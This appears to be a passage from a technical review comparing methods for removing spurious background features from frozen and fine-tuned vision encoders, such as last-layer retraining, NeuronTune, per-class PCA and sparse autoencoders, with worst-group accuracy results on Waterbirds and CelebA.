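A user with background labels can get good results without an autoencoder. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and never trained on Waterbirds, and fitted only a new last layer on balanced validation images. Worst-group accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 81.7% for the autoencoder with PCA. The two methods used different training data, and the validation set has 133 waterbirds on land while the training set has 56. Kirichenko and colleagues also used an L1 penalty and averaged the weights of ten classifiers, each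 trained on a different balanced subset. Still, the autoencoder is mainly useful for someone who wants to study the representation or reuse a cleaned version of it.

In the fine-tuned ResNet-50, the L1 penalty raised WGA from 87.7% to 92.9%, probably because it limits overfitting to the small balanced subsets.

Kirichenko and colleagues scaled every coordinate to the same standard deviation and then applied an L1 penalty, and both steps depend on the axes. An L2 penalty might have reduced overfitting just as much, so the 5-point gain isn't evidence of alignment. Only a comparison with a rotated copy could show that the native axes helped. For an encoder with no rotation gap, there is no particular reason to prefer L1, and L2 is a sensible default.

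### Selecting coordinates from every layer

Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, looked for useful coordinates throughout the network because later layers may discard some core features. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, concatenated the outputs of all its layers and trained a linear classifier on balanced data with a group-lasso penalty. This penalty sums the norms of each coordinate's weights to the classes, and it tends to set all of a coordinate's weights to zero together. They kept the coordinates with the largest weight norms and trained a new classifier on those.

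| Dataset | WGA, last layer only | WGA, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.9 ± 0.5 |
| CelebA (celebrity portraits) | 86.0 ± 0.7 | 88.6 ± 0.5 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3 ± 2.6 | 69.7 ± 1.8 |

The extra layers helped on CelebA, possibly helped on HAM10000, and slightly hurt performance on Waterbirds. Hameed and colleagues note that Waterbirds is the easiest of the three, since ImageNet features already do well on it. Most of the coordinates they selected came from the later layers.

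Like the L1 penalty, the group lasso depends on the axes, so a rotation within each layer would probably make its selection less effective. The method might still be worth trying on DINOv2, because it could also select from the hidden coordinates inside the blocks, which may be better aligned than the output.

### Using the classifier's own mistakes

Some methods need neither masks nor background labels. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, identify suspicious coordinates from a trained classifier's errors:

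1. Fine-tune a network on the skewed training set and run it on held-out images.
2. For each class and coordinate, take the median absolute activation among misclassified images and subtract the median among correctly classified ones.
3. Set a coordinate to zero if the difference is positive for any class.
4. Retrain the last layer on equal numbers of images from each class.

Suppose a coordinate has a median of 1.8 among misclassified waterbirds and 0.6 among correctly classified ones. Its score is +1.2, so the method deletes it. Most misclassified waterbirds are on land, so the coordinate may well respond to trees.

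On Waterbirds, this gave a WGA of 92.2%, compared with 82.7% for the same retraining without deleting any coordinates. WGA was only 78.0% when the researchers identified the coordinates from the training images, which the network may have memorised, instead of the validation images. The validation images are also unusually informative because half of the birds in each class are on the "wrong" background. A user whose held-out images are as skewed as the training set would have far fewer revealing mistakes to learn from.

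Weakening the coordinates instead of deleting them didn't work. In CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature was gender, WGA was 87.3% with full deletion and 73.0% with no deletion. Multiplying the suspicious coordinates by 0.2 gave 71.5%. The retrained layer can undo this scaling by giving those coordinates weights five times as large.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinate generally mixes core and spurious components, and that the coordinates they delete needn't be purely spurious. In their theoretical analysis of a simple linear network, deletion and retraining leave the spurious feature's total weight unchanged and bring the weight on the core feature closer to its ideal value.

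NeuronTune would probably fail if the coordinates were randomly rotated. If we replace the medians with means and ignore the absolute values, the scores for one class form a vector δ, and the score of a rotated coordinate is q·δ, where q is a row of the rotation matrix. This score is positive about half the time for any encoder. The method would therefore delete about half of the rotated coordinates for that class, which would remove about half of the squared length of every direction, including the bird's. NeuronTune's success on ResNet-50 therefore suggests that the native axes are useful there. But Zheng and colleagues had fine-tuned the network on Waterbirds, which may have changed how its features line up with the axes, so the result doesn't carry over directly to frozen encoders.

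### Principal components for each class

People can also look for spurious directions by eye, as Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) did for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. For each class, they multiplied each coordinate by its weight for that class in the network's last layer. These products add up to the class score, apart from a constant. They then applied PCA to the products, using only training images of that class, which splits the class score into one contribution per component.

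A researcher looked at ten components for each class. For each component, the researcher saw the five training images with the largest contributions, heatmaps, and an artificial image that the team had optimised from plain grey to increase the contribution. Going through all classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the findings, 322 spurious components in 233 classes remained. One component of the hummingbird class represents bird feeders, which are visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images.

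To reduce the influence of a spurious component, Neuhaus and colleagues subtract its contribution from the class score whenever the contribution is positive. This requires no retraining. They tested it on photographs that contain the spurious feature but not the object, such as a feeder without a hummingbird. Their measure is the probability that a real image of the class gets a higher predicted probability for that class than one of these photographs, averaged over 100 classes:

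| Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial perturbations | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet-1k | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 0.917 | 0.925 |

They found the components in the first network. For the other two, they searched for the direction that best matched each component, and the improvements were much smaller. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell by 0.6 points in the first network and by at most 0.1 in the others.

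Neuhaus and colleagues also compared components with single neurons in the same network. The five most important neurons for hummingbirds had similar top-activating images and did not capture the feeder, while the components covered more varied subsets of the training images.

This method learns new directions with PCA, which doesn't depend on the axes, but the method still depends on the native axes because it first multiplies each coordinate by its weight. Suppose a class score is z₁ + z₂, where z₁ represents the hummingbird and z₂ the feeder, and the two are uncorrelated and have different variances. The weights are (1, 1), so PCA finds one component for each, and we can subtract the feeder's. After the 45-degree change of axes, the weights become (1.41, 0) and the products become z₁ + z₂ and 0, which leaves a single component that contains both the hummingbird and the feeder.

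### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has no such step. It reconstructs a representation from learned directions, called features. Training minimizes the reconstruction error while penalizing or limiting the number or strength of active features. Rotating the representations doesn't change the error or the number and strength of active features, as long as the learned directions rotate too. This makes sparse autoencoders a natural choice for transformers, where there is less reason to expect the output axes to be special.

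*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) trains sparse autoencoders on every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, expanding 768 coordinates into 49,152 features. It uses background labels to find background features, selecting every feature whose average activation is higher on water images than on land images by more than a threshold. It then sets those features to zero. As a control, it does the same with the native coordinates.

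| WGA | No change | Native coordinates, best layer | Sparse features, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 22.4 | 22.4 | 24.6 |
| CelebA | 77.8 | 78.9 | 81.1 |

Here the CelebA task was to recognise gender, and blond hair was the spurious feature. The sparse features did better than the native coordinates on both datasets. But on Waterbirds the gain was only 14 more correct images out of 642, and Joseph and colleagues report the best-performing type of autoencoder for each layer, so luck may have contributed. When they allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%, WGA rose to 36.6%, which is still very low.

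The gain was probably small partly because the comparison used averages over the skewed training set, where a feature that responds only to waterbirds also appears to respond to water. Joseph and colleagues suggest another explanation, that diffuse features such as backgrounds mix with others as they pass through the layers. Their best results for Waterbirds came from earlier layers than those for CelebA.

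Without background labels, a person would have to recognise background features by looking at them, and two evaluations from 2026 suggest caution about doing so. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched features from CLIP and DINOv2 to human annotations of properties such as the pattern on a bird's belly. They then generated pairs of images that differed in one property and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, but their features tended to respond less reliably to the changes, so moderate sizes were the best compromise.

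Klotz and colleagues also list known ways sparse autoencoders fail. A single concept can split into several features, and concepts that often occur together can merge into one. Merging is a particular problem when removing spurious features, because by definition they occur together with the core feature. If an autoencoder learns "duck on water" as one feature, deleting it does the same damage as deleting a mixed coordinate.

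Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested features from DINOv2, a ViT and SigLIP. A language model read captions of image patches, described what a feature responds to, and then predicted the feature's activation on other patches. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Two of the features they showed to people represented backgrounds. "Water" scored 0.88 and "branches" 0.66, while people who did the same task with the images scored 0.63 and 0.51. So sparse autoencoders can produce recognisable background features. But these two scored far above the averages, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 depending on the encoder, dataset and type of autoencoder. Standard measures of interpretability didn't agree with these scores or, for the most part, with one another, so a user can't rely on any one of them to find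 a good autoencoder.

### Choosing a method

These are reasonable first choices, given the evidence so far. Nobody has compared them all on the same frozen encoder.

| The user has | Clear rotation gap | No clear gap |
|---|---|---|
| Background labels for a few hundred images | Balanced last-layer training with an L1 penalty | Balanced last-layer training with an L2 penalty |
| Background labels for the whole training set, and several tasks that need a cleaned representation | Group-aware autoencoder | Group-aware autoencoder |
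| Masks only | Selection by foreground score | Replacing the background with grey before encoding, if test images have masks too |
| Neither | NeuronTune | Inspection of sparse features by eye |

The last row applies less often than it may seem. Without any background labels, a user can't measure WGA, so they can't tell whether a method has worked. Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all methods, including those that train without group labels, use labelled validation images to choose their settings. They recommend using such images for training as well.
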